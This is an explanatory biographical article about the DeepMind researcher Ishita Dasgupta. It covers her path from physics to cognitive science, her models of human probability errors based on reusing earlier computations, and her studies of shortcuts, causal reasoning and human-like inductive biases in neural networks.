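# Ishita Dasgupta: from computational cognitive science to Google DeepMind

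## Who is Ishita Dasgupta, and how did she get from physics to Google DeepMind?

Ishita Dasgupta is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and works where cognitive science and machine learning overlap. She studied physics in Mumbai and at Harvard, but her doctorate was about human reasoning, and she has since applied much the same ideas to AI systems. On her homepage, as of September 2025, she says she uses machine learning to model how people reason, and methods from cognitive science to find out what opaque AI systems are doing. She hopes that combining the two will lead to more human-like machines.

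In both halves of this work, Dasgupta studies how the problems a mind or machine has already met shape the way it reasons about the next one, including the mistakes it makes. In *Précis for Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, a summary of her dissertation, she observes that cognitive science has looked mostly at mechanisms inside the mind and much less at the mind's surroundings. She quotes the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who thought his colleagues had forgotten that psychology was "a science of organism-environment relationships". On this view, explaining an error requires looking at what came before it. A person who fails a laboratory puzzle may be applying a habit that works well on everyday questions, and a computer system that fails a test may have learned a shortcut that worked on its training data.

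### The basic ideas

Computational cognitive science studies thinking using mathematical or computer models. A researcher builds a model of how people might answer some kind of question, runs it on the same questions that volunteers answer in an experiment, and compares the two sets of answers. The field still uses the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 distinction between computational and algorithmic levels of theory. A computational-level theory describes the problem the mind has to solve and what the best answer would be, while an algorithmic-level theory describes the steps the mind takes to reach its answer. The title of Dasgupta's dissertation uses "algorithmic" in Marr's sense.

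Where the facts are uncertain, the usual standard for the best answer is Bayesian inference, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose that a photograph shows a sink and little else, and someone wants to know whether the room is a kitchen. The rule is:

P(kitchen | sink) = P(sink | kitchen) × P(kitchen) / P(sink)

If a quarter of all rooms are kitchens, and every kitchen has a sink, as does one in three of the other rooms, then half of all rooms have a sink (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3). Seeing a sink should therefore raise the probability that the room is a kitchen from 0.25 to 0.5. This is easy to calculate with two possibilities, but with thousands, such as every object that might be in the room, the formula's denominator becomes a very long sum. For many realistic problems, nobody can compute it exactly.

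A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a standard such as logic or Bayesian inference. Random errors tend to cancel out across many people, but a bias pushes most people's judgements in the same direction, so a good model should be able to predict it.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units whose connections carry numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs match the examples it receives. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and by producing one word after another it can answer questions and carry out tasks. Recent language models have billions to trillions of weights, according to the article *Language models and psychological sciences*. It is very hard to work out a system's reasoning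 from that many numbers, which is one reason to study its behaviour, as psychologists do with people.

### From Mumbai to Harvard

Dasgupta earned a B.Tech. in Engineering Physics from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay in August 2014 and won the R. P. Singh Memorial Prize as the outstanding graduating student in its physics department. That year she also received an Amartya Sen Fellowship from Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences, where she later earned her doctorate. Most of these early dates come from a résumé she wrote while at Princeton.

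Dasgupta did her doctorate in the Department of Physics, but from 2015 her supervisor was the psychologist Samuel Gershman, and she worked in his Computational Cognitive Neuroscience Lab. She was also a teaching fellow for three courses in physics and mathematics. She took statistics with Donald Rubin, who is known for methods of estimating causal effects from data.

Physics and computational cognitive science share some of their methods. Dasgupta's dissertation uses two families of methods to approximate Bayesian inference: Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces a long sum with a limited number of random draws, and variational approximation, which replaces a complicated probability distribution with a simpler, similar one. Both have roots in physics, where researchers developed them to calculate the behaviour of large collections of particles. Dasgupta used them to model how a person with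 little time might weigh up possibilities. One of the earliest entries in the csauthors bibliography *Ishita Dasgupta*, from 2017, has a title that would be familiar to a physicist, "Markov Transitions between Attractor States in a Recurrent Neural Network". Another from that year is "Amortized Hypothesis Generation". Amortization, which means reusing earlier computations to answer a new question with less computation, became the central idea of the dissertation.

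Gershman worked with her on that idea throughout, as did Eric Schulz, a psychologist and statistician who co-wrote the main papers on probability judgement in her thesis. Helmholtz Munich's page *Dr. Eric Schulz* lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard with Gershman and Josh Tenenbaum from 2017 to 2019. As of November 2026, he directs the Institute for Human-Centered AI at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, and is Professor of Machine Psychology at the Technical University of Munich. He and Dasgupta kept working together after both had left Harvard, including on how people and machines learn sequences by grouping them into chunks.

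Two summers away from Harvard turned her towards artificial systems. From May to August 2017 she visited Noah Goodman in Stanford's psychology department, with $10,000 from a Harvard award for graduate students studying mind, brain and behaviour. She led a project on whether sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent sentences, capture how a sentence's meaning depends on the way its words combine. From May to September 2018 she interned at DeepMind in Matt Botvinick's neuroscience research team, where she trained networks that learned by trial and error to reason about cause and effect.

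By then she also had some standing in cognitive science. The International Conference on Thinking had given her a student award for outstanding scientific contribution in 2016. At the 2019 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society she organised a full-day workshop, "Heuristics, hacks, and habits", on how a mind with limited time and computing power can still do well. It had twelve speakers from universities and industry and an audience of more than 150.

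Harvard's record dates the dissertation to 8 January 2020, and the degree followed in March. In *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, Dasgupta (2020) argued that people save effort by reusing earlier computations, and that this usually works well but also produces several well-known biases. Ecological rationality is the view that reasoning is good when it fits the structure of the environment in which people use it. The last part of the thesis extends the argument to neural networks and includes the Stanford and DeepMind work.

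### Princeton and the move to DeepMind

In 2020 Dasgupta became a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton with Tom Griffiths, a leading figure in using Bayesian models to explain human thought. Griffiths starts from the problem people have to solve and asks how far its structure explains what they do, an approach close to that of her thesis. With him she compared how people and neural networks generalise from examples. They kept collaborating after she left, including on a 2024 paper about how language models behave when honesty and helpfulness conflict. Princeton University's *Tom Griffiths receives Schmidt Transformative Technology Fund award* gives his current title as Henry R. Luce Professor of Information Technology, Consciousness, and Culture, and names him as director of the Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence.

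At the top of her résumé from this period, she wrote that she was looking for a job in industry, in research, applied machine learning or data science. She had found one by the middle of 2021. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared the errors of two kinds of image-recognition network with those of people. The paper first appeared in May 2021, and the title page of the 1 July version lists her at "DeepMind, New York". In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) asked whether a learner sorts new objects by a simple rule or by their overall resemblance to objects it has already seen. That paper, from October, lists her under Princeton, with the footnote "Now at DeepMind". Neither the papers nor her homepage gives a starting date, so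 her move can only be placed between the beginning of her postdoc in 2020 and 1 July 2021.

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Dasgupta's frequent co-authors there include Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Felix Hill, who all worked with her on her best-known paper about language models. In that paper, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether the subject matter of a logic problem influences a language model as it does a person.

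Lampinen followed a similar path, from a first degree in mathematics and physics to a doctorate in cognitive psychology at Stanford. He and Dasgupta also studied whether explanations help AI systems learn, and whether a system that only watches others can learn how to run its own experiments. He was still a Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind in March 2025, according to the notice for his Cambridge seminar, *Grammar, reasoning, learning* (Lampinen, 2025). He has since moved to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 paper on AI agents that apply remembered instructions too broadly, lists him there and lists Griffiths, a co-author, still at Princeton.

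Chan, another former physics student, took her doctorate in computational neuroscience at Princeton and is a Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind. She specialises in in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. With Dasgupta and others, she studied whether a model generalises differently from such examples than from what it learned in training, a question that came from the Princeton work on rules and resemblance.

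Hill worked at DeepMind in London on language and on agents, AI systems that act in an environment. Besides the paper on logic problems, he and Dasgupta wrote about language models that plan for an agent in a simulated world. He died in December 2024, as his friend Kyunghyun Cho wrote in *Bye, Felix* (2024).

Machine psychology combines several of these lines of research. It studies language models through behavioural experiments modelled on those in psychology. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues made the case for this approach in *Machine Psychology* (2023). Dasgupta is a joint first author of the August 2024 version, and the co-authors include Schulz, Chan and Lampinen. *Science Advances* published it in 2026 as "Machine psychology for language models".

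### Her present post

Adobe Research has a profile of another Ishita Dasgupta, a computer scientist in San Jose with a doctorate from the University of Massachusetts, Amherst. ML Anthology's entry for "Dasgupta, Ishita" combines the two women's papers. HanDiffuser (on images of hands), SKALD (on assembling video shots) and DATE-LM (on tracing a language model's output to its training data) are missing from the csauthors list for the DeepMind researcher, so they should not count as hers without further proof.

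Dasgupta probably works in New York City. Her homepage gave that location in September 2025, the same place as in 2021, though this evidence was more than a year old by the end of 2026. The July 2024 paper on logic problems lists her in Mountain View, California, but it gives that address for every DeepMind author outside London. Google has its headquarters there, so the address is more likely the company's than her own.

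At least part of Dasgupta's work at DeepMind concerns Gemini, Google's family of AI models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text. On her personal page, in a copy from December 2025, the DeepMind engineer Nikita Saxena says she works on improving Gemini's multimodal understanding and generation, meaning its work across these kinds of material, and that she "closely collaborates" with Dasgupta. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first models, lists Dasgupta under "Contributors", and *Gemini 2.5* (July 2025) includes her in a much longer list. Both lists name hundreds of other people, so they don't show how much she contributed or what she did.

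Her publications give some indication of what she works on. Since 2024 they have included a test of reasoning over several images at once and a study of how badly multimodal models read simple charts. Both would be useful to a team trying to improve such a model. She also continues to work on her older questions. A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning meetings, compares what goes on inside language models with people's judgements of which events are plausible.

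## What did her doctoral work say about why people misjudge probabilities?

People are often good at judging probabilities. When researchers spell out the possible answers, or ask about everyday matters such as how long something will last, people can come close to Bayesian inference. Yet they also make predictable errors. In her dissertation, Dasgupta set out to explain how people can do both.

People's good judgements also need explaining, because exact Bayesian inference often takes too much computation to be practical. A doctor considering 30 conditions, any of which may occur together, would have to add up more than a billion combinations.

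Some psychologists, following Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, concluded that people don't do Bayesian inference at all and use simple rules of thumb instead. Dasgupta objects that this doesn't explain where the rules come from or how people choose the right one. Other researchers think people approximate Bayesian inference as well as their time and memory allow. But most of their models use the same procedure in every setting, so they can't easily explain why people reason well in some settings and badly in others.

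Her own answer combines ecological rationality with amortization, the reuse of earlier computations. Herbert Simon compared human reasoning to a pair of scissors, with the mind's limits as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. In Dasgupta's account, reuse connects the two. It works because everyday questions tend to resemble earlier ones, but it misleads people when a question is unlike those they are used to. She developed this idea in a series of models of human judgement.

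### A search that starts from the question

When people are asked how likely it is that a room with a table in it also contains something whose name starts with C, their answer depends on the examples in the question. They give a higher probability if the question lists "a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object starting with C", and a lower one if the examples are a cannon, a cow and a canoe, even though the probability in question is the same. Psychologists call the increase subadditivity and the decrease superadditivity.

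Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, proposed that people answer by imagining a few objects, one after another, and counting how many fit. Their model uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method in which each draw depends on the one before. The search begins with an object named in the question. When another object comes to mind, the chance of moving to it is:

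min(1, p(new)/p(old))

If the person doesn't move, the old object counts again. The rule compares only two possibilities at a time, so it avoids the long sum in Bayes' rule. Over a very long search, each object turns up in proportion to its probability, and the estimate is correct.

A short search is different. In an invented example that ignores everything else, the probabilities for what else is in the room are 0.20 for a chair, 0.05 for a toothbrush and 0.01 for a canoe. The right answer for C, which covers the chair and the canoe, is then 0.21/0.26, or about 81%.

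Someone who has just read "chair" starts there. If a toothbrush comes to mind next, the chance of moving to it is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. Three times in four, this person stays with the chair and counts two C objects out of two. The average estimate after two draws is 87.5%, which is too high. For someone who starts from "canoe", the ratio is 0.05/0.01, which is above 1, so this person always moves to the toothbrush, counts one C object out of two, and estimates 50%.

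Stopping early can still make sense because every extra draw takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before. Starting from the question is also reasonable in ordinary life, where the things people mention are usually relevant.

Using an invented medical example with eight diseases and 256 combinations of them, Dasgupta and colleagues showed that the model reproduces seven known effects:

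| Effect | What people do |
|---|---|
| Subadditivity | Give a higher probability when the question names typical examples |
| Superadditivity | Give a lower probability when the question names atypical examples |
| Weak evidence effect | Find an outcome less likely after hearing evidence for a weak cause of it |
| Dud alternative effect | Find an option more likely when they see it beside implausible alternatives |
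| Self-generation effect | Give less probability to explanations they thought of themselves than to the same ones from someone else |
| Crowd within | Reduce their error by averaging their own repeated guesses, but by less than if they averaged different people's |
| Anchoring | Stay too close to a starting value, even an irrelevant one |

In the simulation of the weak evidence effect, for example, a patient's grandmother had stomach cancer, which raised the patient's prior probability of the disease from 0.05 to 0.06. This should have made a gastrointestinal illness slightly more likely, but the model's estimate of that probability fell because the search started from an unlikely disease and soon moved to other kinds of illness. Psychologists already knew of all seven effects, so the simulations show that one mechanism could produce them, which is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction.

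The experiments tested new predictions. In the first, 59 online volunteers each answered nine questions about objects in a scene, with 20 seconds per question. Typical examples raised their estimates and atypical ones lowered them, as the model predicts. The model fitted best with 230 draws per question, more than earlier studies had suggested, though many draws were repeats.

In the second experiment, with 180 people, the same examples appeared beside different objects. A bedspread is typical beside a pillow and atypical beside a faucet. Atypical examples again lowered the estimates, so the effect depended on how well an example fitted the scene. This time, however, typical examples didn't raise estimates.

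The last two experiments tested whether both effects grow when people have less time or attention to spare, since they should then make fewer draws. The results only partly supported this prediction. With a limit of five seconds, neither effect was reliably larger overall, and only subadditivity was stronger among the faster answers. When people had to remember three digits, only superadditivity grew. In their discussion, Dasgupta and colleagues write that superadditivity increased under both kinds of pressure, but their results for time pressure don't support this.

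The estimated number of draws did fall, to 170 under time pressure and 110 when people had to remember digits. But the dissertation's 95% interval for time pressure (94 to 246) overlaps the one for the first experiment (191 to 269), so only the memory task clearly reduced the number.

Of the two wording effects, subadditivity has the weaker evidence. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that typical examples did not raise estimates, except for one item with a vague category. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that they saw the effect because their deadline kept the search short. That doesn't explain why the effect was missing from their second experiment, which had the same deadline.

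The model's main advantage over rivals is that it can explain superadditivity, in which naming examples lowers people's probability estimates. Its search moves on quickly from unlikely ideas, which can lower the estimate. In HyGene, an earlier model by Thomas and colleagues, people retrieve possibilities from memory, and naming an example can only raise the estimate. Models that draw each possibility independently have the same limitation.

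### Reusing the last answer

The 2017 model works out every answer from scratch, even when earlier answers could save work. For example, someone might already have estimated how likely a room with a sink is to have a microwave, and how likely a room with a sink and a microwave is to have a toaster. Multiplying the two gives the probability that a room with a sink has both a microwave and a toaster. In "Remembrance of inferences past" (2018), Dasgupta, Schulz, Noah Goodman and Gershman reported three experiments testing whether people reuse earlier answers in this way.

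The method was to bias one answer and see whether the bias spread to the next. In the first experiment, people answered pairs of questions about the same scene. The first might ask about objects starting with W, and the second about objects starting with W or F. Only the first question ever named examples. The results from 78 people, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Wording of the first question | Average first answer | Average second answer |
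|---|---|---|
| Typical examples | 59.35 | 58.47 |
| No examples | 49.67 | 56.83 |
| Atypical examples | 31.42 | 46.38 |

Atypical examples lowered the second answer by about ten points, even though that question didn't mention them. Typical examples had a much weaker effect. A simple comparison showed no reliable effect, but a regression that accounted for differences between people and scenes showed a small one.

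The second experiment, with 80 people, tested whether people were merely staying near the number they had just given. It included pairs of questions with no letter in common, such as C followed by T or R. If people were only staying near their previous number, a shared letter shouldn't matter. Errors on the two questions had a correlation of 0.41 when the pair shared a letter and 0.15 when it did not.

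The same experiment tested whether people remember all the objects they imagined for the first question or only a summary, such as "about 40%". Distracting them during the first question should increase the carry-over if they keep a summary, because the summary will rest on fewer objects, while distracting them during the second should increase it if they keep the objects. The effect was larger when people had to remember digits during the first question (0.8 standard deviations) than during the second (0.56), and Dasgupta concludes that people mostly reuse summaries. The evidence supports this conclusion but isn't decisive. The carry-over from atypical examples was 6.9 points with distraction on the first question and 3.2 with distraction on the second, each with a standard error of about 2.2.

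In the third experiment, Dasgupta and her co-authors changed the scene between questions. After a question about a room with a chair, people might hear about a scene with a book, which tends to appear among similar objects, or one with a road, which does not. Reusing the earlier answer makes sense only in the first case. Among 93 people, typical examples produced a reliable carry-over between similar scenes but not between dissimilar ones, though the difference between the two fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Atypical examples produced no detectable carry-over. The experiments give good evidence that one answer affects the next, but weaker evidence that people reuse answers only when it is useful. They also don't show how people could tell that two scenes are similar, since the measure used to choose the scenes requires already knowing the correct probabilities.

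### Learning which information to ignore

People also make mistakes when there are only two possibilities and no need for a long search, and these mistakes go in opposite directions. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky, people read a description of a man called Jack and judged whether he was an engineer or a lawyer. One group heard that 70 of the 100 men in the sample were engineers, and the other heard that 30 were. The average answers were 50% and 55%, so the numbers made almost no difference, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. In older experiments by Ward Edwards and his students, people guessed which of two bags a handful of poker chips had come from, and they changed their minds too little in response to the chips, which psychologists call conservatism.

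"A theory of learning to infer", which Dasgupta wrote with Schulz, Josh Tenenbaum and Gershman and published in *Psychological Review* in 2020, explains both errors by what people are used to. A medical test shows how. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. After a positive result, the correct probability of disease is:

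(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.31

A learner might have seen almost only diseases that half the patients have. For those diseases, a positive result from this test means an 80% chance of disease. The base rate almost never changed, so ignoring it rarely caused errors. When the learner then sees the rarer disease, it still answers about 80%, which is base-rate neglect.

A learner who had instead seen varied base rates and nearly useless tests would learn to ignore test results and give an answer of about 0.1, an example of conservatism. Both habits worked well on the questions that produced them.

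The economist David Grether's version of Bayes' rule puts both errors in one equation:

log(posterior odds) = a × log(prior odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

Here the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Exact Bayesian inference sets a and b to 1. Setting a to 0 gives 0.8, and setting b to 0 gives 0.1. People usually fall somewhere in between, and can give too little weight to both the prior and the evidence.

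Dasgupta and her co-authors built the learner as a small neural network that takes in the base rate, the strength of the evidence and the observations, and produces a probability. Training reduces the average gap between its answers and the correct ones across all its training questions, so common questions influence it more than rare ones. The network can learn without being given the correct answers, using only the base rates and likelihoods that come with each question.

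This matters for the theory because many accounts of how people choose a rule of thumb assume that they find out whether it worked. People can estimate how likely it is that a new machine could turn a rose into a blackbird, even though they can never find out whether they were right.

With only two units in its middle layer, the network reproduced the main patterns in the economist Daniel Benjamin's review of experiments on belief updating. Like people, it usually reacted too little to evidence, especially when there was more evidence or when each piece was more informative. With eight units, these errors almost disappeared. The theory therefore depends on limited capacity as well as particular experience, since a large enough network can handle rare questions too. The two units don't correspond to anything measured in the brain, and the simulations are meant to match the direction of people's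 errors, not their exact size.

The most direct test was a new experiment that kept the type of problem the same but varied the mix of questions people had seen. According to Dasgupta's summary, this was enough to change how strongly they reacted to base rates and to evidence. An older explanation of conservatism, that people simply avoid extreme answers, does not easily account for findings like this, because it implies that the same correct answer should always produce the same error, whatever came before.

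### Other explanations

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts think people follow the rules of probability but random noise in memory distorts their answers. They explain the influence of one question on the next as a kind of priming, in which recently retrieved examples affect the new answer. Dasgupta regards this account as complementary to her own, in which people reuse earlier answers, because reuse would also produce related errors across questions. Clear evidence that people reuse answers selectively would help to tell the accounts apart, but selective reuse was the weakest result of the 2018 experiments.

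Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater offer another account, the Bayesian sampler, in which people know that a few samples are unreliable and pull their estimates towards 50% to compensate. Someone who imagines three objects, all starting with C, might say 80% instead of 100%. In its basic form, this correction doesn't depend on which questions a person has seen before, so it would not by itself explain the learning-to-infer experiment.

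Dasgupta cites their work as an argument similar to her own. In her version, past experience steadies a noisy estimate by pulling it towards the answers to similar questions. She also suggests that the learned function could supply the starting point for the search in her 2017 model. A person would begin with a quick guess from experience and improve it for as long as time allowed. Her former supervisor's group, the Gershman Lab, has continued this research. Its publications include "Memory as a computational resource", her 2021 paper with Gershman, and a 2022 paper by Marcel Binz, Gershman, Schulz and Dominik Endres on how heuristics can arise from learning with limited resources.

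## How did she show that training shapes what neural networks learn?

Training a neural network is also a form of amortization, because it does most of the computation in advance, and answering a new question then takes little further computation. A network can therefore make mistakes, as people do, when a question is unlike those it was trained on.

Researchers can inspect and change a network's training data, whereas they can't inspect everything a person has experienced. In the last part of her thesis, Dasgupta inspected a network's training data to explain its mistakes, then changed the data to produce abilities the network had lacked.

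### Shortcuts in understanding sentences

The first network she studied was InferSent, one of the best systems in 2018 for turning sentences into lists of numbers. It had to decide whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. It had learned from about 550,000 pairs of sentences. People wrote these pairs by reading a photo caption and making up one sentence of each kind. On new pairs from the same source, InferSent was right 84.8% of the time.

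In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) wrote a new set of comparisons to test whether InferSent understood how words combine. For example, "the woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "the woman is less cheerful than the man" but implies "the man is less cheerful than the woman". The last two sentences contain the same words, so a system that ignores word order has to give the same answer for both and can't get more than half right. InferSent scored between 45% and just over 50% on the test's three types of comparison.

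InferSent's mistakes followed a pattern. When both sentences had exactly the same words, it nearly always answered that the second followed from the first. When one had "more" and the other "less", it nearly always answered that they contradicted each other. It learned these shortcuts from its training data. Contradictions made up a third of all pairs, but only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the most words in common. They made up 61% of pairs containing words with opposite meanings, and 58% of pairs containing a negation such as "not". The shortcuts worked well on these data, much as ignoring base rates works for someone who has only seen base rates that stay the same.

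The researchers then retrained the network from scratch on the original data plus 40,000 comparisons. It got almost every new comparison right, and its score on the original test stayed at 85%. The network had been able to learn the rules, but it had rarely needed them for the original data.

On her résumé, Dasgupta says that the added data improved generalisation from 50% to 85%. The papers give several figures, including a rise from 45% to almost 100% for new combinations of familiar words. In a longer paper, *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) also tested the network on words it had not seen in training. Its score rose from about 48% to 82% for real nouns and to 83% for made-up words, and it reached 85% for long phrases such as "the grumpy man in front of us". She probably means this last result. If so, her claim is accurate for unfamiliar phrases,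 though it uses the highest of these three figures. The added examples also had the same sentence patterns as the test, so the network learned rules for those patterns and not necessarily anything broader about grammar.

The longer paper also describes a case where seeing phrases in training made a network worse at handling them than not seeing them. The researchers used certain phrases in only one type of comparison during training. When they tested the network on those phrases in the other type, it scored 68% or 61%, depending on which type it had seen. A network that had never seen the phrases scored 96%. Dasgupta and colleagues called this context-tying and compared it to the way people's beliefs can interfere with their logic. People can often overcome the problem by thinking longer, but this network could not. Context-tying also limits how much extra data can help, because no dataset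 can include every phrase in every context.

### Learning about cause and effect

If different training data could remove a shortcut, it might also produce a new ability. At DeepMind in 2018, Dasgupta tested this possibility with meta-learning, which trains a system on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one.

Meta-learning has two loops. In the outer loop, the network tries many tasks, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. In the inner loop, the network works on one task. Its weights can stay frozen because its memory carries forward what it has seen and done so far. The outer loop gradually shapes the weights so that this memory works as a learning procedure, which the network can then use on new tasks.

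The ability she wanted was causal reasoning, which takes more than spotting correlations. In an invented example, half the people in a town are young. Of the young, 80% exercise and 90% are healthy, and of the old, 20% exercise and 50% are healthy. Exercise itself has no effect on health. Then:

P(healthy | exercises) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

P(healthy | made to exercise) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

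In this example, people who exercise are healthier only because more of them are young. If everyone had to exercise, 70% would be healthy, the same as before. Age is a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes them look directly connected. Someone who knows people's ages can work out the 70% figure from observation alone, but without the ages they would usually need an experiment.

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues gave an agent artificial problems of this kind. Each problem had five variables, linked at random by positive and negative effects, and one was always hidden. The agent had four steps to gather information. Then the program set one visible variable to −5, and the agent had to choose the variable that would have the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it chose. The final test used 408 arrangements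 of causes, none equivalent to any in training.

The researchers trained agents in three settings and compared each with a rival that lacked one kind of information or reasoning:

| Setting | What the agent could do | When it beat its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Pick a variable and see a case where it happened to equal 5 | It beat perfect use of correlations when the variable in the final question had a cause of its own |
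| Intervening | Set a variable to 5 and see what changed | It beat the observing agent when there was a hidden confounder |
| Counterfactual | Intervene, then answer what would have happened under a different intervention | It beat the intervening agent when random variation decided the answer |

In each setting, the advantage appeared where causal theory predicts it. This is more convincing than average reward, which differed only marginally between the intervening and observing agents (p = 0.06). Agents that chose what to observe or change also did better than agents that chose at random, so they had learned something about designing experiments.

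The study is good evidence that these agents used more than correlations. Its summary includes the stronger claim that they learned to perform "do-calculus", the formal rules for working out the effect of an intervention. The agents' choices tended to agree with those rules, but the experiments didn't examine what the network computed. The problems were also small, with five variables (six in a follow-up) and no feedback loops, and the test problems used the same kind of equations as the training problems. Success on them doesn't show that an agent could work out the causes of a disease or a recession.

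On her résumé, Dasgupta describes this as the first demonstration that causal reasoning can arise from model-free reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error learning without an explicit model of the environment. The paper makes the same claim but adds "to our knowledge". *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a review she co-wrote, uses the study as an example of reasoning that emerges because it helps with the training problems.

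### When good scores mislead

Dasgupta's next study showed why such careful comparisons matter. Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Meta-learning can give a network a new inductive bias, but the network's design already makes some things easier to learn than others, so two learners may do well on the same tasks for different reasons.

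In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020), Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues compared people and agents on a game like Battleship. The player uncovers tiles on a 7×7 grid, trying to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, the red tiles formed a chain, a tree or a loop according to simple rules.

The control boards didn't come from these rules, but they had similar numbers of red tiles and similar patterns among neighbouring tiles. To make them, the researchers trained a network to predict a hidden tile from all the others, then used its predictions to redraw random boards one tile at a time.

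Fifty people played, half on each set, with no practice. The agents trained for a million games. People did better on the rule-based boards than on the control boards, while the agents did better on the control boards. In one example, once people had recognised a chain, they followed it without a mistake, but agents kept trying tiles to the side.

People also beat the agents overall, so the agents might just have been worse players. To check this, the researchers gave the agent a convolutional layer, which makes it easier to use patterns among nearby tiles. The new agent beat people on the control boards but still lost to them on the rule-based ones, so general skill couldn't explain the difference.

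The agents had learned useful statistical patterns without learning the rules that produced them. A good score on new boards would not have revealed this. One weakness of the comparison is that a neural network made the control boards, and its biases may have made them easier for another network to learn. The study also tested only standard agents, and Kumar and colleagues say that agents with other designs, or much richer training, might learn the rules.

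### Using people's descriptions in training

Two years later, many of the same researchers tried to give an agent a more human inductive bias. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) used a smaller version of the game, on 4×4 boards.

This time the main boards came from people. Each participant saw a board with one tile covered and chose that tile's colour so that the whole board would follow "a very simple rule". The next participant received the completed board with a different tile covered. After many turns, the boards that people found natural came up most often. A network made the control boards by the same procedure. An agent trained only on people's boards still did better on the network's boards.

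Other volunteers then described 500 of people's boards in words, with 9 to 12 descriptions for each board. An existing language model turned every description into a list of 768 numbers. While the agent learned the game, it also had to predict the list for the board it was uncovering. Training reduced the sum of two quantities:

total loss = game loss + c × average squared error in predicting the description

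The constant c sets how much the descriptions count. The agent never received them as input, but it used the same part of the network to predict them and to play, so learning to predict them changed how it played.

For comparison, some agents predicted lists of the red tiles' positions, or the board itself. Others predicted numbers from DreamCoder, a system that writes short programs to draw each board. Only one of the two DreamCoder versions could save useful pieces of program as new commands.

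| What the agent also predicted | Which boards it did better on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The network's |
| The board itself | No reliable difference |
| Lists of tile positions | The network's |
| People's descriptions | People's |
| Programs without saved commands | No reliable difference |
| Programs with saved commands | People's |

The agent showed the human pattern only when it was trained with people's descriptions or with the programs that had saved commands. Both tend to be short because they use abstract ideas. A person might write "a U shape" instead of listing the position of every tile. The descriptions and programs also tended to be short for the same boards, which suggests that they used some of the same ideas.

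The more human-like agent, which also predicted people's descriptions, did better than the original agent on people's boards but worse on the network's. This helps rule out the explanation that the extra task simply made it a better player.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, named this one of its 13 outstanding main-track papers. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, Agarwal, Oh and colleagues (2022) praised it as "a clean approach to incorporating human biases". But the test used only 16 tiles, and Kumar and colleagues warned that collecting enough descriptions for a larger problem could cost too much. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) proposed a method in which people don't have to write descriptions. It adjusts a small network on top of an existing language model to match people's judgements directly.

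### Learning to experiment by imitation

The agents in the 2019 causal study learned by acting and receiving rewards, whereas language models are trained mostly on text that people wrote. Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causal inference, had argued that a system trained only to fit observed data can't get beyond correlations.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues found a way around part of this objection. Text includes reports of experiments. Reading them could teach a system how to find the causes at work in a new situation, even if the reports don't reveal those causes.

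They trained an agent to copy the recorded actions of an expert program. For each set of five variables, the expert changed every variable in turn, then used the results to raise one of them as far as possible. Variable D never affected variable E in the training records, even indirectly, but it strongly affected E in the test, and the agent had to discover this itself. The agent earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched two simple rules of thumb or two strategies based on correlations.

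Two further tests showed that this success depended on the agents being able to change the variables and on the variety of their training data. Agents that could only watch the variables did much worse. Agents trained on 428 different causal structures, instead of the 1,277 in the main experiment, generalised less well, and those trained on 195 did poorly.

Explanations helped agents in harder tasks. In one, the agent saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and had to find out which feature earned a reward. Agents learned more readily if training also required them to predict a sentence explaining each result. In another version, the rewarded object was always unusual in all three ways, so agents couldn't tell from the data which one mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape then chose by shape when the features were separated.

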